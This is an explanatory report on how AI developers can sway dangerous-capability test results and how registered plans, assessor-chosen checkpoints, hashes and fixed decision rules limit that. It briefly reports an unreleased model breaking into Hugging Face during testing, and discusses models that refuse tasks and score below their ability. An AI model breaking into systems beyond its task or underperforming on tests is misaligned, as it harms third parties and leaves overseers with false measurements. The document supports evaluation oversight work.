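# Limiting AI developers' choices in dangerous capability tests: advance plans, assessor-chosen models, verified identity and fixed decision rules

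## What can a developer still choose once the test is fixed?

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model could substantially help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models run these assessments because the results help determine what safeguards a model needs and sometimes whether they can release it. The practice is new, and developers wrote most of its rules for themselves.

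The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds of assessment. Developers can compare a new model with an older one that they already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, they may stop there. If it does not, they can identify a skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique, and test whether the model supplies it. The third kind is a simulation in which novices work through the main steps of a mock attack, with and without the model, and the developer measures how much more often the model's users succeed. The developer chooses which of these methods to use for each model.

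### Who runs the assessment and what the result decides

The developer's own staff usually run the test. The Forum advises some separation between the people who build a model and the people who assess it, but this is an internal arrangement that the company can change. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Governments have also started to intervene. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for room to carry out capability assessments.

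The consequences of a test result depend on thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer's policy, or a law, requires extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. The company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee reviews the evidence, judges what risk remains and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

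OpenAI's policy is still changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its compliance with Californian and European rules. By August the company was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) gives two causes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*: an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, and another model, Astra, looked close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met that threshold, the first of its models to do so. Later that month, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said it was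 still working on a framework to codify this.

As of 2025, other developers' policies also left a good deal open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only the written policies, judged by the standards of much older industries, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Still, an outsider could not have predicted from most of these policies what the company would do with a given test result.

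### One model, from training to release

One way to limit a developer's choices is to standardise the test. In an invented example, a company is training a model called Heron, and a standards body has fixed 200 hacking tasks, the wording of each, an answer key and a threshold of 60%. If Heron solves 60% of the tasks or more, the company must add expensive safeguards before release.

The company would therefore like a low score, whereas developers usually want high scores in AI tests. Crossing such a line can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. This incentive can matter even if nobody at Heron's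 developer cheats, because whenever a judgement call comes up, one answer would cost the company less.

Heron trains for three months, and every few days the company saves a copy, called a *checkpoint*. The company then picks which checkpoint to test. An early checkpoint knows less, while a late one may have learned to refuse hacking requests, which makes it fail tasks it could do. The Forum's report covers both problems, noting that a test before fine-tuning (later, more specialised training) may reveal little and that a sound comparison has to separate inability from refusal.

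A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a computer, it needs a *harness*, the surrounding software that gives it prompts, tools and memory, lets it retry, and controls what happens next. On the same 200 tasks, one harness lets Heron run a command, read the error message and try something else, while another gives it a single guess.

A developer can also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's strongest performance. This may involve rewriting prompts, training the model briefly on similar tasks or letting it think for longer. A threshold concerns what Heron can do at its best, since attackers will put in effort of their own. But a team can truthfully report that it ran the standard test whether it spent two days on elicitation or two months.

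Heron's answers also vary by chance, so the result depends on the *number of runs* and the rule for combining them. Suppose Heron solves a task one time in five. It will probably fail if the company runs the task once, but if the company runs it ten times and counts any success as a pass, Heron will pass about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Either procedure is defensible, depending on whether a real attacker would get one attempt or many.

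Suppose Heron solves 114 of the 200 tasks, and 12 of its failures happened because the test computer crashed. Whether it crosses the line then depends on *exclusions*. If the company counts the crashes as failures, the score is 57%, which is below the line. If it drops those tasks as invalid, the score is 114 out of 188, or 60.6%, which is above it. The *scoring of odd cases* matters too, because someone has to decide whether Heron succeeded on a few of the remaining tasks. It may have broken in through a flaw that the answer key's writers never noticed, or done everything except the last step and then refused to finish.

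*Timing* is easy to overlook as a choice because it looks like scheduling. The company might assess Heron before its own staff start using it, or only in the week before launch. An early assessment can miss what later training adds, while a late one means staff use a capable model that nobody has measured. OpenAI's Hugging Face breach shows the harm that a misjudgement at that stage can do. The company had not been monitoring the model responsible. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

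Say the company settles on 57%. With 200 tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way, so Heron's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 64%. The company then chooses *how to read an unclear result*. It can declare Heron below the threshold, test again, or add the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI faced a real case of this in August 2026, when its evidence showed only that Astra might have reached Critical. It took the cautious course, pausing work on the model and running more evaluations before designating it Critical. OpenAI's framework left that decision to the company's own leadership.

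Finally, Heron goes on sale, possibly with *changes made after the test*. The company might train it a little further, compress it so that it runs more cheaply, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter. A *hash* can help detect some of these changes. It is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and even a tiny alteration to the file produces a different string. Two people can compare hashes to check that they hold the same model without showing it to each other. However, a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) doesn't cover the tools, filters and instructions around them, which also shape what users get.

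### Four measures and the choices they target

Each measure below would take some of these nine choices away from the developer, or at least make the developer's use of them visible.

| Measure | How it works | Choices it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the assessment plan | The developer lodges a dated plan for the test, its scoring and its consequences before anyone knows the results. | Number of runs, exclusions, scoring of odd cases; timing in part |
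| Assessor's choice of model and settings | An independent assessor picks the version to test and the conditions of the test. | Checkpoint, harness, effort |
| Cryptographic proof of identity | Hashes, and signed statements from protected hardware, link the tested model to the one that serves users. | Changes after the test |
| Fixed decision rule | The developer commits beforehand to what it will do if the result is ambiguous. | Reading of an unclear result |

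The measures also depend on one another. An assessor who picks a checkpoint needs a hash to verify that the developer handed over that checkpoint and not another one. Registering a plan, by itself, reveals the developer's choices more than it limits them, since a developer can register a weak harness, use exactly that harness, and still have followed its plan. The measures limit timing least, because a plan can set a test date but cannot easily stop the developer from using the model internally before then.

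### Does fixing one choice just move discretion to the next?

A standing objection to all such reforms is that they shift the developer's discretion elsewhere without reducing the total. If a rule fixes the checkpoint, the developer will put less effort into the harness, and if a rule fixes the harness too, the developer will find more reasons to exclude runs. The objection is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about behaviour. If it is right, then after a rule removes one choice, developers should change how they use the remaining ones in ways that offset the rule.

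Criminologists have argued for decades over the same idea, which they call the "hydraulic" effect because a liquid pressed down in one place rises in another. American states adopted sentencing guidelines from the late 1970s onward to make judges' sentences more uniform, and critics replied that judges' power over sentences would pass to prosecutors, who decide what to charge and what to bargain away. Miethe (1987) noted in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing* that most researchers took this shift for granted, and tested whether it happened.

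Minnesota was a good place to look because its sentencing guidelines tied judges tightly to two factors, the severity of the offence and the offender's criminal record, while leaving prosecutors unregulated. Miethe compared 4,380 convicted felons in eight counties, some from two years before the guidelines and some from two periods after them. If discretion had shifted to prosecutors, plea bargains should have become more common, and a defendant's race, sex, marital status or employment should have had more influence on who got one.

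Neither happened to any great extent. The share of felons who received some kind of plea bargain was 76% in the 1978 sample, 65% in the 1980 sample and 75% in the 1982 sample. The average severity of the initial charge barely changed, so prosecutors do not seem to have inflated charges to bargain them down. Some practices did change. Dismissals of charges rose from 33% to 39%, differences between counties grew, and unemployed felons became less likely than employed ones to win a concession on their sentence. But felons who were male, non-white, single and unemployed had been much less likely than others to get such a concession before the guidelines, and that gap disappeared afterwards. Miethe concluded that displacement is "not inevitable". He credited rules of evidence, prosecutors' daily dealings with judges and defence lawyers, and their offices' informal policies with limiting it, but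 conceded that his statistical approach could miss subtle adaptations.

Later evidence points the other way. *Measuring and Explaining Charge Bargaining* (Piehl and Bushway, 2007) compared one county in Washington State, where the guidelines were strict, with two in Maryland, where they were voluntary. Charge bargains were more frequent in Maryland but changed sentences more in Washington, as the hydraulic theory predicts. A count of bargains alone would have suggested the opposite. The study compares three counties at one time rather than one state before and after a reform, so something other than the guidelines may explain part of the gap. It still exposes a weakness in Miethe's test, because he measured how often prosecutors struck bargains but not how much each one reduced prison time.

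The analogy with AI testing is imperfect, mostly in ways that should worry a regulator. In Minnesota, discretion had to pass from judges to prosecutors, whereas Heron's developer already holds all nine choices. The developer also faces no equivalent of the judge and the defence lawyer unless an outside assessor is brought in. The sentencing studies can't show how much each choice affects Heron's score. Leaving the harness open hardly matters if it changes the score by one point, but if it changes the score by twenty, a rule that fixes the other eight choices may achieve very little.

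## How far can the remaining choices move a result?

A developer can move a score without changing the test by running it several times and reporting the result that suits the developer. A different harness or scoring rule can also move a score, sometimes by more, but the effect of picking among results is the easiest to work out because it mostly follows from arithmetic.

### The lowest of several results

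Suppose Heron can solve 63.4% of hacking tasks like those in the test, which puts it above the 60% threshold. Its scores on 200-task tests will vary around that figure with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 3.4 percentage points, so its true rate is one standard deviation above the threshold. Heron will score below the threshold on a single test, and be wrongly cleared, about 16% of the time.

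Now let the company run the test N times and report only the lowest score. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve, the score it can expect to report is

expected lowest score = true score − e_N × standard deviation

where e_N depends only on the number of tests. The chance that at least one test falls below the line is 1 − 0.84^N, because 0.84 is the chance that any one test correctly lands above it.

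| Tests to choose from | e_N | Heron's expected lowest score | Chance that at least one test clears Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.4% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 59.4% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58.2% | 82% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 57.0% | 97% |

The first few tests lower the expected score the most. Five tests lower it by four points, while going from ten to twenty lowers it by only about one more. A company could therefore get a misleading result without running a large number of tests.

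Experiments with ordinary benchmarks fit this arithmetic well, though there the bias raises scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two systems with identical true performance but tried more versions of one than of the other. Reporting the best version's score inflated the result by 1.5 percentage points with three versions and by 4.0 points with fifty. The ratio between those two figures is almost exactly what the formula predicts, since e_N is 0.85 for three versions and 2.25 for fifty.

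Luck also inflates the top scores on public leaderboards, where the selection happens among many companies' models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the top model's score on each sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were inflated by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 models scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 points was luck. Seven of the 13 increases in the record on this benchmark in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

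The effect shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For Heron, that would mean writing 600 more hacking problems.

### Results that resemble one another

The table overstates what a developer could usually gain, because real results are rarely independent. Two checkpoints saved a few days apart will mostly fail the same tasks. Even two unrelated models' scores will be somewhat correlated if they face the same 200 problems, since the test's writers may have happened to pick an easy batch.

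If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the expected drop is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten results and a correlation of 0.5, the chance of wrongly clearing Heron at least once falls from 82% to about 54%. At 0.9 it falls to about 30%, still nearly double the risk from a single test. Having ten results gives the developer an advantage unless they are perfectly correlated.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) gives a reason to check carefully any developer's claim that its checkpoints are too alike for selection to matter. Yang and Chen examined how many hidden variants a company could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being convincing. In their examples, 27 related variants called for the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

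The correlation proved easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen compared the answers of five variants of one small model on two tests, one with 14,042 exam questions and the other with 1,319 maths problems. Pooling all the questions gave a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard they studied weights each test equally, so the smaller maths test accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the final score, and the variants agreed much less on maths. With that weighting, the correlation was 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole exam subjects instead of single questions. A developer that picked whichever figure suited it would be making the kind of choice the correction is supposed to control.

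### Luck and a weaker model need different remedies

The bias described so far comes from choosing among results that differ by chance, and reporting every run removes it. If Heron's developer published all ten independent results, anyone could average them, and the average would be above 60% more than 99% of the time. Retesting the chosen version on new tasks also works. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, scoring on tasks not used in the selection kept the bias within 0.4 points, however many versions a system had tried.

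Full reporting doesn't help if the developer tests a weaker model than the one it releases. Suppose the company tests an early checkpoint of Heron that truly solves 55% of the tasks, but sells the finished model. Ten honest results will cluster around 55%, and a hundred will give a more precise estimate, which makes the wrong number look more reliable. The remedy is evidence that the tested model and the released model are the same.

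A developer can choose a weak checkpoint without doing anything wrong. If it tests ten checkpoints and releases the one that is truly least capable, the public gets a less dangerous model and the low score is accurate, except for any part of it that is due to luck. The best-documented dispute over picking among results is about this distinction between real differences and luck.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

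Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from head-to-head results. Voters should prefer a model with a 50-point lead over its opponent about 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) reported that a handful of companies were privately testing several unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. Some of the paper's researchers had a stake in the matter because they worked at Cohere Labs, whose parent company has models on the leaderboard. Others were academics from Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*).

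They analysed about two million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public records leave out private tests, so they also ran a script between January and March 2025 that asked anonymous models who had trained them. It started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and found 64 private models from ten providers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, compared with ten for Google and one for the start-up Reka. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. These counts are approximate because the script probably missed some models and models can be wrong about their own origins. Some of the operator's own models answered that they were ChatGPT.

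The researchers could not see the private models' scores, so they estimated Meta's possible gain by simulation. The paper gives two inconsistent figures. According to its summary of findings, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but according to the body and appendix, testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. Both figures cannot be right for the same simulation, because the expected best score can only grow as more variants are tested.

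The lower figure is probably the current one. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the leaderboard's operator objected to a claimed gain of 100 points and to a simulation that only drew scores from a bell curve. The paper now describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley–Terry model, so the authors seem to have redone the work and left an old number in the summary.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The experiment covered only these two pairs, and the margins of error overlapped in both. But a company that can keep the higher of two scores benefits even if the difference isn't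 statistically significant.

Private testing also gives a company more data about the test. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received under 30%. Training a model on such data raised its results on a related benchmark by up to 112% in relative terms.

### The operator's reply

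LMArena, which ran the site, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for xAI or OpenAI. It also pointed out that the 112% gain came from a fixed set of 500 questions scored by an AI judge, not from votes on the site.

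LMArena's main objection was that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It argued that if the variants do differ in quality, helping a company find the best one is part of what a leaderboard is for. In its view, only gains from luck are a distortion. It estimated these at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said they would fade as new votes came in.

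The two sides disagree less about the effect of luck alone than their language suggests. Singh and colleagues' appendix puts the gain from picking the best of 50 identical variants at 17.7 points. Their calculation uses an approximation that is too high for 50 variants, and the exact value of e_N gives about 14. Either gain could still move a model several places, because four models fell within the 17-point gap between the identical copies.

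By contrast, luck would explain little of the simulated 50-point gain. For the best of 20 variants to gain that much, the variants' measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, and real differences would produce one of about 26 (standard deviations do not simply add). On these assumptions, roughly 47 of the 50 points would come from real differences in how much voters liked the models, and about three from luck. LMArena is right that the part from real differences is not a statistical error, but it is harmless only if the company releases the winning variant and if pleasing the site's voters is a fair measure of quality.

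### Llama 4 Maverick

The first of those conditions had already failed at the start of April, when Meta released Llama 4. A mid-sized model called Maverick went straight to second place with a score of 1417, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release*. Voters had judged a different model from the one people could download.

Meta had disclosed this in fine print, which described the entry as an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. When asked, a Meta spokesperson said, "we experiment with all types of custom variants". The entry's name on the site included the word "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models.

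In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model, and promised to update its policies. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the downloadable version to the site. That version reportedly ranked 32nd, although Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* took the figure from a user's post.

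A fall from second place to 32nd is far larger than any effect in the dispute over luck. More votes would not have removed the gap, because voters did prefer the experimental model. A full list of Meta's private scores would have been enough only if it also identified which of the models Meta was releasing.

### How the leaderboard's rules changed

In its defense, LMArena cited a policy it had published in March 2024, when it was called LMSYS. In it, the group promised to list only models that outsiders could use (LMSYS, 2024). After the criticism, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated openly that every provider could test multiple variants before release. LMArena also began a public list of retired models in June 2025 and committed to sharing all the votes behind the public rankings from July.

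LMArena, since renamed Arena, had also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The later rule covers any model that a company first tested anonymously, but it no longer specifies a number of votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, April 30 version), such a model's score stays "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive after release.

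The same version contains a rule that fits the Maverick case. A company that wants a model ranked before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. However, the policy describes no technical check of the company's confirmation.

Both provisions remain in Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it will finish the test and publish the score, so the company can't withdraw after a bad start. A company testing an unreleased model can still withdraw, and it receives the results privately. The policy does not require anyone to disclose how many variants a company tried. Arena has therefore reduced the advantage a company can gain from luck, but has not made the selection visible.

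### When a low score pays

All of this evidence comes from settings where companies want high scores, whereas Heron's developer has an incentive to prefer the lowest result. None of these studies found a developer choosing a low result on a dangerous capability assessment, and OpenAI's decision to designate Astra as Critical shows that a company will sometimes accept a result that goes against its interests.

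Still, a developer that wanted a low score would have an easier task than Meta, which had to build a model that voters liked. Every training run produces weaker checkpoints that the developer could submit instead of the final model, and it takes no skill to test a model in a way that understates its abilities.

Arena's remedy for luck would also be hard to copy in dangerous capability tests, because it relies on thousands of new votes that the public supplies for free after release. An assessment in which novices work through a mock attack is slow and expensive, and its main purpose is to inform a decision before release, so there may be no later measurements to correct a reassuring result produced by luck. Outsiders also had an unusually good chance of exposing the Maverick substitution, because Meta had published both the downloadable model and the fine print.

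One response would be to make developers report their highest score. That suits a threshold meant to capture a model's best performance, but it would produce false alarms instead of missed detections. A model one standard deviation below the threshold would have an 82% chance of crossing it at least once in ten independent tests. A regulator might accept those false alarms for the sake of caution, but developers would have a good reason to run as few tests as possible, since each additional one could only hurt them.

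## What must an assessment plan fix in advance, and how is it locked?

A developer can pick the most convenient result only if it decides the details of the test after seeing some scores. Registering an *assessment plan* means recording those details before seeing any scores, with a date that others can check.

The US Food and Drug Administration already requires drug companies to specify how they will handle the data from a confirmatory trial. They must archive that plan before they analyse any data showing which patients got the drug (Olken, 2015, *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*).

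AI developers' safety policies are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy 25% on whether it defined its thresholds in numbers. Anthropic put numbers on one threshold for automated AI research but did not say how it would measure them. Another threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons such as biological ones. A plan has to turn such phrases into a test and a score.

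### The contents of a plan

Olken's checklist for economists covers the main outcome, the exact definition of each variable, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. A plan for testing an AI model needs more entries. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, offers a template that adds the exact model version, its settings, the full text of every prompt, and limits on time, output and retries.

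The plan below applies both lists to Heron, the invented model with a threshold of 60% on 200 hacking tasks. Its developer files the plan on 1 February.

| Item | Entry in Heron's plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the tools and effort of a small criminal group, Heron solves fewer than 60% of tasks of this kind. |
| Choice of model | The last checkpoint saved before noon on 1 March, retrained so that it does not refuse. The developer records its hash that day. |
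| Tasks | All 200 tasks in version 1.0 of the standard, with the wording unchanged. |
| Harness | Version 2.3, with a command line, memory and error messages but no internet access. |
| Budget | Two hours and 2 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, after six weeks of elicitation on 60 separate practice tasks. |
| Number of runs | Five attempts at every task, all of which count. |
| Exclusions | If the test computer crashes, the developer repeats the attempt once. Any attempt still missing counts as a success. |
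| Scoring | Heron succeeds if it retrieves a hidden password by any route. Two AI judges decide cases where it stops one step short, and people review the disputed ones if the judges disagree on more than 25%. |
| Primary outcome | The number of successful attempts divided by 1,000. |
| Analysis | A 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole tasks, because five attempts at one task tend to turn out alike. |
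| Permitted changes | Corrections go into a new dated version. The old one stays on file, and the final report lists every difference. |

What the company will do if the interval straddles 60% belongs in a further entry, the decision rule.

Olken suggests that a plan is precise enough if two programmers could each prepare the data from it without asking questions and arrive at the same answer. A plan that specified only "Heron's success rate" would fail this test, because one programmer might average the five attempts at each task while the other counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If Heron has a one-in-five chance of solving a task on each attempt, the first method gives 20% on average and the second 67%.

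The plan names a single *primary outcome* for a similar reason. If the company listed three and any one of them could clear the model, it would have three chances to pass by luck. The usual correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of outcomes, so 5% becomes about 1.7% for each of the three.

Practice tasks should be separate from the reported ones, because a team that adjusts its prompts on the tasks it will later report can tune the score in either direction. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that work together on AI testing, therefore recommends using a few tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they would suit Heron badly. Basing the final result on only 50 of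 the 200 tasks would double the margin of error, from about seven percentage points to 14. Heron's developer would do better to write extra tasks for practice and save all 200 for the assessment.

### Three ways to lock a plan

The simplest way to lock a plan is to file it in a public registry. The American Economic Association runs one for social science experiments, which timestamps each plan so readers can check that nobody changed it later. Olken notes that researchers worried about rivals copying their ideas can keep a plan private until a later date.

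Developers of AI models have a stronger reason for secrecy. A detailed plan for a biological test might show an attacker which steps matter most, and published tasks can end up in the training data of future models. Instead of publishing its plan, a company could deposit it under seal with a regulator. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for enforcing limits on AI research, with high-risk organisations lodging their research plans with a verification authority. If forbidden research then took place, either the authority had misjudged the plan or the researchers had evaded registration. Evading registration would itself be a flagrant violation, so researchers would have less room to plead an honest mistake. But the public would have to trust the regulator to compare a sealed plan with what the company did.

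A published hash requires less trust. The company keeps the plan secret but publishes its SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string computed from the plan by a standard formula. After the test, the company releases the plan, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The company should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider who knew the template could try every plausible combination of values until one matched the published hash.

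A company could still publish the hashes of two plans, one that averages five attempts and one that counts only the first, then reveal whichever clears the model. It could also reveal neither. To prevent both, a regulator would have to accept only one hash per assessment and treat a plan that is never revealed as a failed test.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, July 2026) shows how a hash can be used in practice. The study tested whether three AI models could reason about unfamiliar physics, including an invented world where a push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. For each world, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts into one file before collecting data for the study. Zhang then wrote the file's SHA-256 hash into its header and tagged that version in git, which records versions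 of a project's files.

An automatic check recalculated the hash whenever someone saved or proposed a change to the project, and blocked any change that altered the plan without updating the hash. Zhang could correct a real flaw only by creating a new version with its own hash and flagging the difference alongside any results. The software also compared the model version that each provider's servers reported with the one Zhang had specified, and stopped if they differed.

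Two numbers in Heron's plan come from this study: the five attempts and the 25% limit on disagreement between AI judges. The limit was worth setting in advance because Zhang found that judges reliable in one world were not necessarily reliable in another.

Whoever controls a git project can change the plan and its hash together and rewrite the project's history, so Zhang's description of the method as "irreversible" is too strong. The check is good at catching unannounced changes to the plan within a team. The team can prove the plan's date to a sceptic only if someone outside the team has kept a copy of the hash from the start.

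### Does registration make sense for cheap experiments?

Vaccaro quotes an objection from Horton and colleagues, who study AI models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. They wrote that it is hard to see what registration would achieve "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment".

Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. A psychologist has to recruit and pay participants, so running 50 versions of a study and publishing the best one would be too expensive. Ordinary AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their tasks and scoring are fixed, so there is less to vary. Experiments on AI agents are cheap and also let the researcher change the prompt, model, settings, retries and scoring. A researcher can search through thousands of combinations, and the discarded ones don't appear in the published paper.

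To show how much this can matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, people's tendency to be swayed by a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and truthfully reported that all three shared the human bias.

A developer would have less room than this suggests, because some of the variation came from using different models and questions, and a testing standard would fix the questions. Heron's test falls between a benchmark and an open-ended experiment, because its tasks are fixed but its harness and elicitation are not. Vaccaro's argument applies least to trials in which novices work through a mock attack. Companies must pay and supervise the participants, so few would run ten trials and report only one.

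### Good reports and justified assumptions

A less demanding approach is to let developers test as they like and require a thorough report afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests, and a reader can give full, half or no credit for each. The criteria include the model version, the elicitation methods and the qualifications of human graders. They apply only to the reporting, so a company that fully describes a bad test can still score well.

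Two of STREAM's recommendations come close to registration. Developers should state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before the test. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a company tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five listed conditions hold.

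However, for full credit a developer need only state *whether* it registered its interpretation, so a truthful "no" appears to earn as much as a "yes". The criterion on repeated tests has a similar gap. It requires the number of runs behind the published statistics, so a company that ran a test ten times and averaged the two lowest scores could apparently satisfy it by reporting two runs. McCaslin and colleagues kept these requirements modest because they wanted a standard that would add little work to a rigorous assessment.

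In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter requirement, but for the assumptions behind developers' tests. They want regulators to make developers list and defend these assumptions, for example that the tasks are a good measure of the real danger and that the company has drawn out the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the arguments, and AI development would have to stop if the experts found them inadequate.

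This would catch a weak harness that a developer registers and then uses exactly as planned. If Heron's harness allows one guess per task, the company is assuming that attackers give up after one failure, and a competent reviewer would reject that assumption. But *Declare and Justify* does not require the company to choose its harness before seeing the results, so the company could run several and write a persuasive defence of the one that produced the lowest score. A regulator could close both gaps by making the company register its justifications along with its plan.

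The proposal would also restrict developers much more than registration would. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for models that might cause harm without human direction. Applied literally, their rule could halt much of the work at the leading companies, regardless of test results.

### When a commitment helps

A binding analysis plan is useful when the person with the data wants a different decision from the person who has to make it, and also knows things that the decision-maker does not. Kasy and Spiess (2024) point out in *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* that someone who analyses data only to make their own decision gains nothing from such a plan, because they have no reason to cheat themselves. One of their examples of a useful plan involves a drug company and its regulator. A developer that hopes to avoid expensive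 safeguards is in much the same position as the drug company.

In their model, the analyst can hide results but cannot falsify them, and the decision-maker cannot tell whether a missing result existed. Suppose researchers may have tried a treatment at two sites, and a regulator accepts a 5% chance of approving an ineffective treatment. If the regulator analyses whatever it receives, researchers with data from both sites can submit whichever looks best of the first result, the second and the two combined. This raises the chance of approving an ineffective treatment to about 11%.

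In Kasy and Spiess's example, if the regulator rejected every application that lacked results from both sites, it would turn down even an excellent treatment more often than not. The first site has a 90% chance of producing data and the second has a 50% chance, so both will produce data only 45% of the time.

A plan avoids this problem. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose any test that keeps the error rate to 5%. They know which sites are running, so they can choose a test that makes good use of those sites. The regulator then applies that test and assumes the worst about any result that the researchers planned to use but did not report. Kasy and Spiess prove that, within their model, no workable rule does better.

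For Heron, assuming the worst means counting missing attempts as successes. If the company reports only 900 of the 1,000 attempts and Heron succeeded in 513 of them, its score appears to be 57%. Counting the missing 100 as successes raises it to 61.3%, which is above the threshold. The company therefore gains nothing by leaving out a successful attempt.

Olken observes that researchers often work with a government or charity that wants its programme to look good, and that agreeing on a plan beforehand protects them from pressure to slant the findings. Safety teams inside AI companies can face similar pressure from managers with a launch date to meet, and a plan agreed in advance could protect them too.

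### Rehearsing in private

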